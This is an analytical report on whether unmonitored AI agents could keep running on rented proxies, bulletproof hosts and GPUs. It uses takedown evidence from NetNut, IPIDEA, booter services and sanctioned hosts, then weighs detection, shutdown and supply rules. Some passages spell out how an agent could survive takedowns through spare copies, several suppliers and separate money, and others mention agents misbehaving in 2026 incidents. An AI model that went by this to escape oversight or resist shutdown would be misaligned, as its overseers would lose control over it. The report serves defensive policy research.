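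On June 18, Krebs on Security reported in *'Popa' Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) that researchers at several security firms had connected NetNut to Popa, a botnet that had used millions of television boxes as relays over four years. NetNut's owner, Alarum Technologies, is listed on Nasdaq. In *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and counted 316 clusters of hostile activity passing through suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June.

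On July 2 the FBI, working with American tax investigators and several companies, seized hundreds of domains in an action against the proxy network NetNut. Google disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and Play Protect began disabling apps that contained NetNut's code. One of NetNut's main sales domains stayed up at first, which led some observers to think the FBI had seized the wrong one. But Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that the action had already hit the control servers. This suggests that a working website is poor evidence that a seller can still deliver.

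Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports hourly counts of NetNut's addresses. Layer3 Intel had been sending about 2 million requests an hour through NetNut to map them. On the afternoon of July 2 it still saw 1.27 million addresses in an hour. Seventeen hours later the count was below half its usual level, and by July 5 it had fallen by 99.9%. NetNut also had disruptions in June, but recovered within hours each time.

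NetNut's ownership may explain why it did so much worse than IPIDEA. Its owner, Alarum, is a listed company with shareholders, employees and bank accounts to protect, while IPIDEA's operators could ignore an American court and rebuild. Ynetnews' *Israeli tech firm Alarum crashes after FBI probe into proxy network* reports that Alarum promised to cooperate with investigators and suspended traffic through the affected services over the weekend of July 4 as a precaution. Some of the collapse may therefore have been the company's own decision.

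Alarum Technologies' shares fell by about 67% in a week. Bleiberg (2026), in *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices*, reported that the FBI was investigating whether NetNut, an Alarum unit, had a role in hijacking household devices. In a later July update, Alarum said it still did not know exactly what had caused the disruption. It had started an outside investigation and cut a third of its staff, and was considering whether to restore the service. In August, Rosen Law Firm announced a class action on behalf of investors (*ALAR Investors Have Opportunity to Lead Alarum Technologies Ltd. Securities Fraud Lawsuit*, 2026).

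Wes (2026), in *NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown*, asked whether attackers had lost capacity or only changed routes. Of the 33 million addresses Layer3 Intel had seen on NetNut in the network's last 30 days, 51% had turned up on other proxy networks within two weeks. However, household addresses change often, so many of the rest would have disappeared even without a takedown.

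To allow for this, Layer3 Intel ran the same check from June 4, while NetNut was still operating. Of the addresses seen on NetNut in the two days before each date, 86.3% reappeared elsewhere after June 4, compared with 78.8% after the takedown. At June's rates, 17.96 million of the 33 million addresses would have reappeared, but 16.90 million did. The takedown therefore removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market, or 3% of those NetNut had recently used.

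This result is compatible with Google's statement that NetNut lost millions of devices. NetNut could no longer sell access to them, but other companies could still sell access to most of them. Layer3 Intel is not neutral, since it argues that Google chooses its targets to protect its search business. Its baseline also comes from a single month, and an address that reappears may have passed to a different device. Still, Layer3 Intel compared the takedown with an ordinary period, and most accounts of takedowns include no such comparison.

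The effect on prices is harder to establish. The ten providers' rates from August, six weeks after the seizure, showed no obvious sign of a shortage, but determining whether the takedown raised prices would require the same providers' rates from June. On reliability, one company that sells search results collected through residential proxies reported a 99.6% success rate over the 30 days to July 18, although its responses sometimes slowed. Layer3 Intel attributes the delays to Google's new checks on known proxy addresses, not to the loss of NetNut.

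Smaller takedowns have sometimes reduced the quality of the addresses for sale. After Lumen disrupted a proxy service called NSOCKS in 2024, the service struggled for six months and began reselling addresses from NetNut and IPIDEA. It warned customers that these might be of "worse quality". When Dutch police disrupted another service, ASOCKS, its botnet went down and had not returned when Lumen wrote its account. But ASOCKS kept running with almost no downtime by buying addresses from other networks.

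This kind of recovery depends on another seller having spare addresses. NSOCKS restocked from two networks that have since been hit by takedowns too. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes that lasting disruption would require targeting several connected providers together. Such an operation would be a much better test of the sceptics' view that closures can hit many sellers at once.

### What sanctions can switch off

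In November 2008, the networks that carried traffic for McColo, an American bulletproof host, disconnected it. Its servers had controlled several large spam botnets, so worldwide spam volume fell sharply. It climbed back over the following months as spammers found other hosts.

Sanctions usually work more slowly. They forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with a sanctioned host, and they freeze any property it has there. Banks and token issuers may then block its money. But an American order does not turn off a server in Russia or oblige a Russian network to stop carrying its traffic. To take the host offline, governments need the cooperation of its suppliers or the power to seize its machines.

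In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers. The police could do this because the machines were in the Netherlands. Customers on those machines lost service immediately, whatever happened to the rest of the company.

The United States sanctioned another host, Aeza Group, in July 2025. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* describes how Aeza rebuilt its operations with new infrastructure and leadership. By November, officials had sanctioned Hypercore, a British company they accused of helping Aeza, along with Aeza's alleged new director and two companies that had supplied technical infrastructure. Aeza had therefore reorganised in less than five months. Its customers may have had to change addresses, which is a much smaller problem than losing their files.

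The November 2025 sanctions also covered Media Land, three of its leaders and three affiliated companies. Media Land's customers had included the extortion groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play, and one security company had traced attacks from its servers back to at least 2015. Zach Edwards, an analyst at the security company Silent Push, told CyberScoop that Media Land would remain online until the networks connected to it cut it off. There were two, one run by a Russian company and the other by a British one. Sanctions give a government far more influence over the British company, but Media Land could stay online through the Russian network if that connection had enough capacity.

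The hosting service run by Media Land's operator failed five months later, while he was under house arrest in Russia on fraud charges. Western sanctions may have made his business less profitable or less secure, but only the Russian authorities could detain him.

The Stark Industries case shows how a legal restriction differs from a seizure. After European sanctions, another company was still using its infrastructure until Dutch investigators seized 800 servers in May 2026, about half as many as MaxiDed had active at its peak. The FBI's seizure of Virtualine's sales domain had less effect at first, because a customer's site kept running.

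These cases show that sanctioned hosts can keep operating, but none includes before-and-after prices or a count of the customers who stayed or lost service. Edwards described the hosting market in November 2025 as "thriving and growing", which suggests that customers could find replacements. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, thought the sanctions would still make criminals' work much harder. Both could be right if hosting remained easy to buy but customers regularly had to pay to move to new hosts.

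### A market that researchers measured more closely

The best evidence on takedowns comes from a different illegal service, DDoS-for-hire sites (also called booters), which customers pay to flood a website or home connection with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars. Like proxies and bulletproof hosting, booters have resellers, take cryptocurrency and advertise on the open internet.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police action against booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of all booters then operating. The second wave, on May 5, 2023, took 13 domains from 11 booters, including nine hit in December. Police also arrested several operators, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned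 visitors they were breaking the law.

The researchers worked with the police and had unusually good access. They ran the page that visitors to the seized domains landed on, so they could count the visitors. They also checked 207 booters every Monday to record how many attacks each one advertised, and compared these figures with three independent records of attacks over two years. Two came from decoy servers that attackers tried to misuse, and the third came from NetScout, a company that protects networks.

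Attacks rise and fall with school holidays and other events, so a simple comparison of December with January could mislead. Vu and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how many attacks to expect from the long-term trend and the time of year, and then how far the takedown moved the count. Its result for each dataset is a coefficient, β, from which the proportional drop follows:

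drop = 1 − e^β

For the Hopscotch decoy network, β was −0.499, so attacks were about 39% below the expected number. The table gives the approximate weekly counts and the drops that the published coefficients imply.

| Dataset | Before the first wave | After it | Drop allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
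| NetScout, attacks of the type booters commonly sell | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most. NetScout's count of another type of attack, less typical of booters, showed no statistically significant fall, which makes it more likely that the takedown caused the drop. But attacks often decline around Christmas, so the researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit. The second wave of takedowns had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets.

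Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never came back. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The nine that police took down twice were faster the second time, setting up a new site a median of one hour after registering a domain. Sellers that survive repeated takedowns may therefore learn to recover faster.

The seized booters that returned after the first wave attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than their old sites had. Attacks recovered anyway, apparently because new small booters opened and customers found other services. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

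Part of the effect came from fear of arrest. Some operators left the trade, and forum users began to think arrest was more likely. An earlier British campaign spent a few thousand pounds on online advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal, which kept demand flat in the UK for six months while it rose elsewhere. Such warnings might still frighten people who sell to an AI agent, but there is little reason to expect the agent to fear prison.

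### Why a market can recover without its customers

The table applies the three measures to each action. In several cases the available evidence covers only one or two of them.

| Action | Capacity removed | Time to recovery | Price or reliability for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | One host; spam fell sharply | Months for spam | Servers unreachable at once |
| 911 S5, 2024 | A network that had used 19 million addresses | No lasting shortage visible | Market prices kept falling |
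| Zservers, February 2025 | 127 servers | No public measurement | Immediate loss for customers on seized machines |
| Aeza, July 2025 | No public count | Under five months to reorganise | Probable disruption from moving |
| Media Land, November 2025 | None at first | Not applicable at first | An outage of several days in April 2026, after an arrest |
| IPIDEA, January 2026 | A quarter of its addresses for months | Hours for service, five months for size | Many storefronts closed |
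| Stark's successor, May 2026 | 800 servers | No public measurement | Immediate loss for customers on seized machines |
| NetNut, July 2026 | Almost all its own supply, but about 3% of its addresses from the market | Still suspended later that month | Customers had to find another seller |
| Virtualine, October 2026 | A sales domain | No public measurement | At least one site stayed online |
| Booters, December 2022 | 48 services; 20% to 40% of attacks | Six weeks for attacks | Nearly half the services never returned |
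| Booters, May 2023 | 11 services; no clear effect on attacks | About two days for services | New addresses and often new accounts |

Supply usually returns, as the third column shows, which supports the view that the markets are enough. But a market can recover through new sellers serving new customers, while some of the old customers never get their service back. An agent benefits only if it is still running and able to buy when the new sellers appear.

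When police seize a server, a human criminal who was using it from elsewhere can rent another the next morning, but an agent whose only copy ran on it stops running and cannot look for a new host. Even if the old host returns 19 hours later, there may be nobody to log in, restore the files and restart the program.

Losing a proxy service is much less serious. The agent would still be running on its own server and could look for another provider through the server's ordinary connection. It might miss a deadline or lose an account that depended on a particular household address, but it would have time to recover. NetNut's service declined over 60 hours, which would have been ample time for an agent that noticed the trouble and had money outside its NetNut account.

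An agent with copies at two hosts is safer, provided that it can replace one before it loses the other. MaxiDed's records suggest a daily failure rate, λ, of about 0.0068 for its riskiest servers. If replacing a lost server takes T days, the chance that the remaining one fails in the meantime is

1 − e^(−λT)

If the agent replaces a host in one day, the chance is about 0.7%. If replacement takes six weeks, as long as attacks took to recover after the booter takedown, the chance is about 25%. How long the agent waits for a replacement therefore matters far more than whether the market eventually regains its old size. The formula again assumes that the two hosts fail independently.

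Having accounts with several sellers in advance would shorten the gap. If a customer had chosen two of the 48 seized booters at random, there was a 22% chance that neither would return. With four, the chance was below 5%. These figures overstate the risk of losing service because about half the market was still operating, but they also understate it because many of the booters that returned had erased their records and made customers register again.

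Customer accounts sometimes survive a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018, one reappeared within three days on a domain registered six months earlier. The researchers' old username and password still worked there, so a customer of that service needed only the new address. Operators often announced new addresses in chat channels, so an agent would have to know where to look and distinguish a real announcement from a trap.

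Automated customers may not notice a takedown. Vu and colleagues found software still sending requests to seized booters months later, including hundreds a day from what appeared to be a single customer. A simple script will keep sending requests until somebody corrects it. A capable agent should recognise repeated failures and try another seller, but it could lose time if it only checks its suppliers occasionally to save money.

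The evidence so far favours the sceptics if an agent keeps everything with one seller, especially one that hosts its program, and favours their opponents if the agent has spare copies, money and accounts elsewhere. Those preparations cost money, and the self-funding agents with public accounts could barely pay for one copy. Takedowns of sellers would have less effect on an agent that runs on stolen machines. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents bought from these markets, so closing NetNut or Media Land would not have stopped them.

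### Following customers through the next takedown

Police hold some records, such as MaxiDed's database, that could show how a host's customers fare after a seizure. Researchers working with the police could track the customers' wallets and websites and record how many were active again after a day, a week and six weeks. They would need to distinguish customers who failed to recover from those who chose to quit, which is difficult without messages explaining why they stopped.

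A controlled test would give clearer results. Researchers could keep harmless accounts with a large sample of proxy sellers, hosts and GPU companies, and record prices and success rates every hour. When a takedown closed some of these businesses, the accounts with the others would show whether prices rose or service worsened across the market. The weekly visits by Vu and colleagues show that researchers can track an illegal market this way for years.

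The same researchers could run simple agents in a closed simulation built from those records. Each agent would start with the same money, but some would have one supplier and others several. The simulation would close suppliers on the same dates and in the same combinations as the real takedowns. If most agents with three or four suppliers kept running through the IPIDEA and NetNut takedowns and the hosting seizures, takedowns at their present pace would be a weak defence. If most of them stopped because their apparently separate suppliers failed together, a few well-chosen actions could disrupt agents far more than the market's quick recovery suggests.

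## Whether an agent spread over many suppliers could be found and cut off

Police aim takedowns at sellers, but stopping one particular agent would require finding every machine it runs on and getting the owners to switch them off faster than the agent can replace them. Each supplier would have some evidence of the agent's activity, but probably too little to recognise it. Once investigators had identified the agent, cooperative suppliers could shut it down within days, but a single uncooperative host could delay the shutdown for months.

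### What each supplier can see

| Trace | Who can see it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a company's model | The model company | Strong, because the company sees every request; absent if the agent runs its own weights |
| GPU use | The company renting out the GPUs | Weak for a paying customer, better for a stolen account |
| Large file transfers | The hosts at each end and the networks between them | Strong when weights leave a developer, weak when anyone can download them |
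| Cryptocurrency payments | Anyone, on most blockchains | Good for connecting wallets, poor for identifying who controls them |
| Proxy traffic | The website, the household's internet provider and the proxy seller | Good evidence of a proxy, poor evidence of an agent |
| Repeated behaviour | Each website, for its own accounts | Useful for linking accounts, but can change with the model |

A GPU rental company knows how many processors a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It usually has no reason to examine what the customer's programs are doing. A language model that runs day and night looks much the same to the company whether a chatbot business operates it or no one does. Heavy use stands out more on a stolen account.

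File size matters most while a model is being stolen. The weights of leading models fill terabytes, and a developer can stretch a theft from days to months by limiting how much data leaves its data centre, according to a March 2026 assessment of fully autonomous hacking agents. If an agent starts from an open-weight model, there is no theft to detect, and its host sees only a download that many lawful customers also make.

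Payments are probably the best evidence for connecting an agent's accounts. An investigator who learns one of the agent's wallet addresses can usually list the other addresses it has paid, but needs the sellers' records to find out which servers the agent paid for.

Proxy traffic is harder to interpret. IST notes that households' internet habits vary so much that relayed traffic can be indistinguishable from a family's own. Even when a website correctly identifies a proxy, the person or program using it is much more likely to be a company checking prices than an unmonitored agent. In *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat*, Gold (2026) argues that internet providers should look for clearly suspicious traffic from homes and warn the households. That would help households remove proxy software, but it would not identify whoever had been renting their connections.

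Copies of an agent that run the same model may choose similar account names or try things in the same order. Volunteers used such habits to find likely agent posts on at least 14 websites. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a May report on detecting offensive cyber agents, expect signatures based on these habits to be harder to establish than those of conventional attacks, and to go out of date sooner. One signature can identify an entire ordinary botnet because every machine in it does the same thing, whereas an agent can adapt at each step, and its habits may change when its model or tools do.

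### Why one trace is rarely enough

Suppose a payment company has 100,000 automated visitors in a month, and ten of them are unmonitored agents. Its test catches 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other visitors. The company will flag about 1,009 visitors, of which only nine will be unmonitored agents. If a second company has an equally good test based on different evidence, and the two compare results, both tests will flag about 18 visitors, including eight unmonitored agents. These numbers are invented, but false alarms often outnumber real finds in a search for something rare, and the usual remedy is to combine independent evidence.

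Companies often lack evidence that other companies hold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues contrast two hacking campaigns. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, so Anthropic could see most of the campaign. Over roughly ten days, the company banned the accounts, warned the targets and worked with the authorities. In February 2026, researchers discovered a campaign against the Mexican government and water utilities. The attackers had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company could see only part of the campaign.

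Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this kind of fragmentation to increase. They also expect agents to attack many targets at once, which would overload security teams and extend beyond the single industry or country that each information-sharing body serves. They propose "detection-in-depth", which combines evidence about who an agent is, what it does inside a network, and what other organisations have seen. They recommend identifiers for agents, AI tools that sort security alerts, decoy systems (honeypots), a common alert format, and an international exchange through which companies would share alerts.

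An agent identifier is a digital credential that an agent presents when it contacts another organisation. In one example from the report, a hospital registers an agent that submits insurance claims. An identity provider issues a signed token containing a unique identifier, the hospital's name, the underlying model and the actions the agent may take. The recipient can use a registry to verify these details and check whether the credential has been revoked.

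An unmonitored agent would probably have no identifier, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the same of most agents that attackers host themselves. Identifiers would mainly help defenders rule out honest agents. If 90% of the payment company's lawful visitors had trustworthy identifiers, and it tested only the rest, its false alarms would drop from about 1,000 to 100. But a hijacked agent may still have a valid identifier, and the scheme would do little until many agents have identifiers and many organisations check them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure, where regulators already have influence.

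Honeypots need less cooperation. A defender sets up a fake server or database that no honest user has reason to touch, so almost any visitor is suspect. In one experiment, autonomous attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. A honeypot could also imitate a marketplace for computing power, which might attract an agent that only wanted to rent some. Most honeypots, though, would catch only agents that break into systems, so an agent that paid its rent by doing odd jobs might never encounter one.

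The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, still only a proposal in May 2026, is the measure that best fits an agent with many suppliers. AI companies, cloud platforms and other providers would pool their alerts and coordinate their responses. Coverage would be poorest among the suppliers that an agent without an identity would most want to use, since bulletproof hosts and botnet operators have no reason to join.

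Even a modest chance of detection adds up if the agent has to keep buying. An agent with ten servers as short-lived as MaxiDed's riskiest ones would lose about two a month, so it would make 24 replacement purchases a year. If each purchase independently had a chance *q* of exposing the agent, the chance of exposure within a year would be

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁴

This comes to 38% at 2% per purchase, 71% at 5% and 92% at 10%. An agent is therefore unlikely to last long on rented machines even if sellers don't recognise most agents. But sellers need to report what they notice, because an agent whose account is closed will just make another purchase.

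### From the first alert to the last copy

Suppose an agent has copies of its control program on servers in the Netherlands, the United States and Russia. All three copies send requests to one model on rented GPUs in Canada, and the agent pays for everything from a single wallet.

Somebody first has to notice the agent. The British safety testers took about three days to notice that their agents were misbehaving online, and OpenAI took eight days to start investigating the intrusion at Hugging Face. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside leading AI companies could not have hidden a sizeable unauthorised deployment from an active investigation in early 2026, though METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) predicted that such deployments would soon become more robust. An AI company owns the machines and the records, and it can stop everything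 without asking anyone. On the open internet, the records belong to many companies, some of them hostile, and it may be nobody's job to start an investigation.

Investigators next need to link the agent's accounts. Suppose a bank complains about the American server. The host can provide the customer's contact details, login records and payment address, if the law allows it or a court orders it. Investigators can use the payment address to identify the wallet, then find its payments to three other companies. If the agent used a different wallet for each supplier, they would have to rely more on the agent's behaviour and on connections between its machines.

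Investigators can easily locate the machines if the agent connects to websites directly from its servers. If it uses a residential proxy, they need records from the proxy seller, and perhaps from a reseller too. A seller in another country may not respond to a court order, so police would have to ask police there for help.

Then each supplier has to act, preferably at the same time. If ten hosts each have an independent 90% chance of closing the agent's account before it can make a replacement, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. At 99% each, it is 90%. If one host refuses, the agent keeps that server until somebody finds another way to cut it off. Virtualine kept a customer's site online for about nine months after the first complaints, which would be long enough for an agent to rebuild.

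Investigators can get around an uncooperative host by targeting a different supplier. In this example, the Russian server might stay online for months, but its program would have no model to direct it once the Canadian company turned off the GPUs. The agent probably has fewer copies of its model than of its control program, because GPUs are expensive. An agent with a small model on each server would not have this weakness.

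Last, investigators have to check for copies of the agent. They should preserve each server's contents before anyone wipes it, since the files may list other machines, accounts and wallets. They can then watch the known wallets for spending and look for similar activity elsewhere. A month without activity is weak evidence that the agent is gone, because a backup could be sitting unused on a disk. Investigators need to eliminate the files that make this agent distinct, such as its instructions, notes and keys. If it used an open-weight model, the model itself will still be available to anyone.

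The March 2026 assessment recommends matching the response to the evidence. If there are early signs of trouble, a provider could suspend an account or slow down its GPUs. If there is strong evidence of a major danger, it could physically cut the power, cooling or network connection at the data centre. The assessment recommends physical switches for the most serious cases because an agent that is good at hacking might sabotage digital ones. A power cut would also stop other customers' machines, so it would be hard to justify if the agent were only late in paying for its compute.

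If the agent is running on hacked computers, their owners may not know it is there. The US Justice Department has used a search warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' computers, but only within the United States. Internet carriers could also discard traffic to and from machines they knew the agent was using. Some researchers have considered temporarily shutting down large parts of the internet, but many companies and governments would have to cooperate, and the shutdown would do enormous damage to everyone else.

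Defenders might also stop an agent by feeding it text that makes its model malfunction. According to the assessment, this is unlikely to work, because finding such text usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts and defenders might be in contact with the agent only briefly. It would be easier against an open-weight model, since defenders who had identified the model could test text on their own copy.

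According to the assessment, many of these measures would probably slow an agent down or raise its costs without eliminating it, and authorities could keep a population of stray agents in check through constant pressure, much as they do with cybercriminals. Many sceptics would accept that outcome, but Segerie, who warned that a single surviving copy could spread again, presumably would not.

### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

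Technical options are of little use if nobody has decided when to use them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising a loss of control. They disagreed about which abilities could lead to one and which warning signs to look for. AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with few independent checks.

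Somani and colleagues also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended a shared definition, tracking of computing resources, and regular drills in which developers practise escalating an incident. They also wanted governments to consider making incident reports mandatory. Tracking is the recommendation most relevant to rented machines, because it could reveal an agent's growth before it did any visible harm.

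RAND also tested how officials might react to an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played members of the committee that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth exercise was the only one whose participants were all officials.

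The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants did not know who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate and had no known motive.

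Participants most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to China and to an AI agent conflicted. If China had done it, they thought the United States should prepare for a military move against Taiwan. If an AI agent had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

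Participants found that the government could not quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model and that much of the necessary talent was in private companies. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk or whether the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down all of them. There was no detailed plan for finding compromised machines and turning them off. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

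That last judgment is weak evidence about real agents, because the scenario's premise was that the agents had already spread worldwide. The exercises are better evidence about preparation, because even experienced officials had no plan for the steps between learning of an agent and switching off its machines. Shutting down an agent on only a dozen rented servers would require many of the same steps.

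RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals misused a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT. A Europe-wide crisis could easily involve hosts in all three countries, so a joint exercise would be a useful next step.

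### Rules that would make supplies harder to get

Governments and companies can also try to keep an agent from getting supplies. The measures below mainly address the view that an agent could get all it needs from markets, and each deals with a different part of that view. They would do much less to stop an agent that used stolen accounts or its employer's machines.

| Measure | Status | Cost to lawful users | Claim it answers |
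|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for GPU customers | Mostly sellers' own policies in March 2026 | Paperwork, less privacy, exclusion of people without documents | Enough sellers will not ask who is paying |
| Identity checks for proxy customers | Sellers' own policies | Less privacy for journalists and researchers | A new proxy account is easy to get |
| US ban on disguised bots | A House bill, in committee in September 2026 | Limits on investigations, archiving and personal AI agents | An agent can pass for an ordinary visitor |
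| Limits on proxy code in apps | Rules set by device makers and app stores | Less income for app makers, more advertisements | Household addresses are cheap and plentiful |
| Official guide on bulletproof hosting | Voluntary advice | Blocks that also affect innocent customers | Tolerant hosts are easy to find and keep |
| Sanctions on payments | Binding in the countries that impose them | Frozen funds and lost service for some honest customers | A wallet is as good as a bank account |

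Identity checks on GPU customers would probably constrain an agent most. In March 2026, even the major cloud companies' basic checks served mainly to ensure payment, although business accounts also had to provide registration or tax details. The assessment from that month urges governments and industry to adopt stronger checks designed with AI agents in mind. It also suggests that only registered agents should be able to open financial accounts or make payments above a certain size.

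Governments could limit the burden on customers by requiring checks only for large rentals. A student renting one GPU would not have to send a passport, while a customer renting 40 linked H100s would. This would work well against agents that run the largest models, which already have few unchecked sellers to choose from, but it would do nothing about agents whose models fit on a single gaming card. Extending the checks to single GPUs would cover these agents too, but would affect far more honest people.

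KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes the proxy company Bright Data as saying that it checks every customer and that its practices have now undergone a second audit by the accounting firm PwC. The other providers that Spur named in its study of television apps also claim to have rigorous checks. These company policies protect the public only if resellers apply them too. A legal duty to vet customers would therefore have to cover whoever sells to the final customer, and it would be difficult to enforce against a botnet operator.

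American legislators have also proposed regulating automated visitors. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which three members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require web crawlers to identify themselves and state their purpose, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties from violators. The bill was still in committee on September 23 and will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

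Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that journalists, security researchers, archivists and lawyers sometimes have good reason to visit a website without identifying themselves. The bill forbids a "person" to deploy a disguised bot, so it could reach somebody who released an agent, but it would not deter the agent after that person had gone. Its main benefit to defenders would be similar to that of agent identifiers, because undisclosed bots would be easier to pick out if honest operators disclosed theirs.

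App stores can act against proxy code without waiting for a law. Spur found such code in more than 42% of the apps in LG's television app store and more than a quarter of those in Samsung's. LG then said in July 2026 that it would suspend apps whose developers did not remove the code, and Samsung has since banned it too. VPNCentral's *Over a Third of LG and Samsung Smart TV Apps* reports that Roku had already restricted such code, while neither LG nor Samsung had published a comparable rule when Spur did its research.

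Under the bans, some app makers will lose income, and some viewers will have to watch advertisements they avoided by sharing their connection. Bright Data argues that those viewers agreed to the exchange on a dedicated screen. Spur replies that a single prompt on a television is not enough, partly because a child may accept it. The bans should protect many households, but an agent could still get addresses from computers, phones, botnets and unofficial television boxes. IST suggests that retailers could help with the unofficial boxes, which an app-store ban does not reach.

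The main official measure against bulletproof hosting is a guide that CISA and agencies from five other countries published in November 2025. It advises internet providers and companies to keep a list of addresses they are confident are malicious, review it regularly, and filter traffic where the benefit justifies the risk. It also recommends that internet providers verify new customers' identities and bank details, which would make it harder for a bulletproof host to lease equipment through them.

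None of this is compulsory, but CISA suggests that internet providers could agree on a code of conduct and write it into the contracts under which they exchange traffic. They might block a host's malicious addresses for 90 days, then ask the host for evidence that it had removed the customers responsible, and repeat the block if it had not. An agent's server would keep running during a block, but it could not reach anyone whose provider took part.

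Blocking a whole network to stop a bulletproof host can cut off hospitals and shops along with criminals, because the bulletproof servers may be only a small part of that network. CISA therefore advises narrow filters, a record of the reasons for each one, and a quick way for people to challenge a mistake. It hopes that blocks will push criminals towards ordinary hosts that respond to complaints. That would help against an agent too, because a cooperative host can save the evidence before closing the account.

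Of these measures, only sanctions already have legal force, and only where a government has imposed them. Sanctioned hosts often stay online, so Zach Edwards of Silent Push, quoted by CyberScoop, wants police to put more pressure on the networks that connect them to the internet.

To sanction an agent itself, a government would have to identify its wallets. It could then ask stablecoin issuers to freeze them, which might stop every copy of the agent at once if the copies shared their money. Freezing the wrong wallet could leave an honest business unable to pay its staff, so the government would need good evidence that the wallet belonged to the agent. Suppliers' records would be the best source, but a host that ignores court orders is unlikely to provide them.
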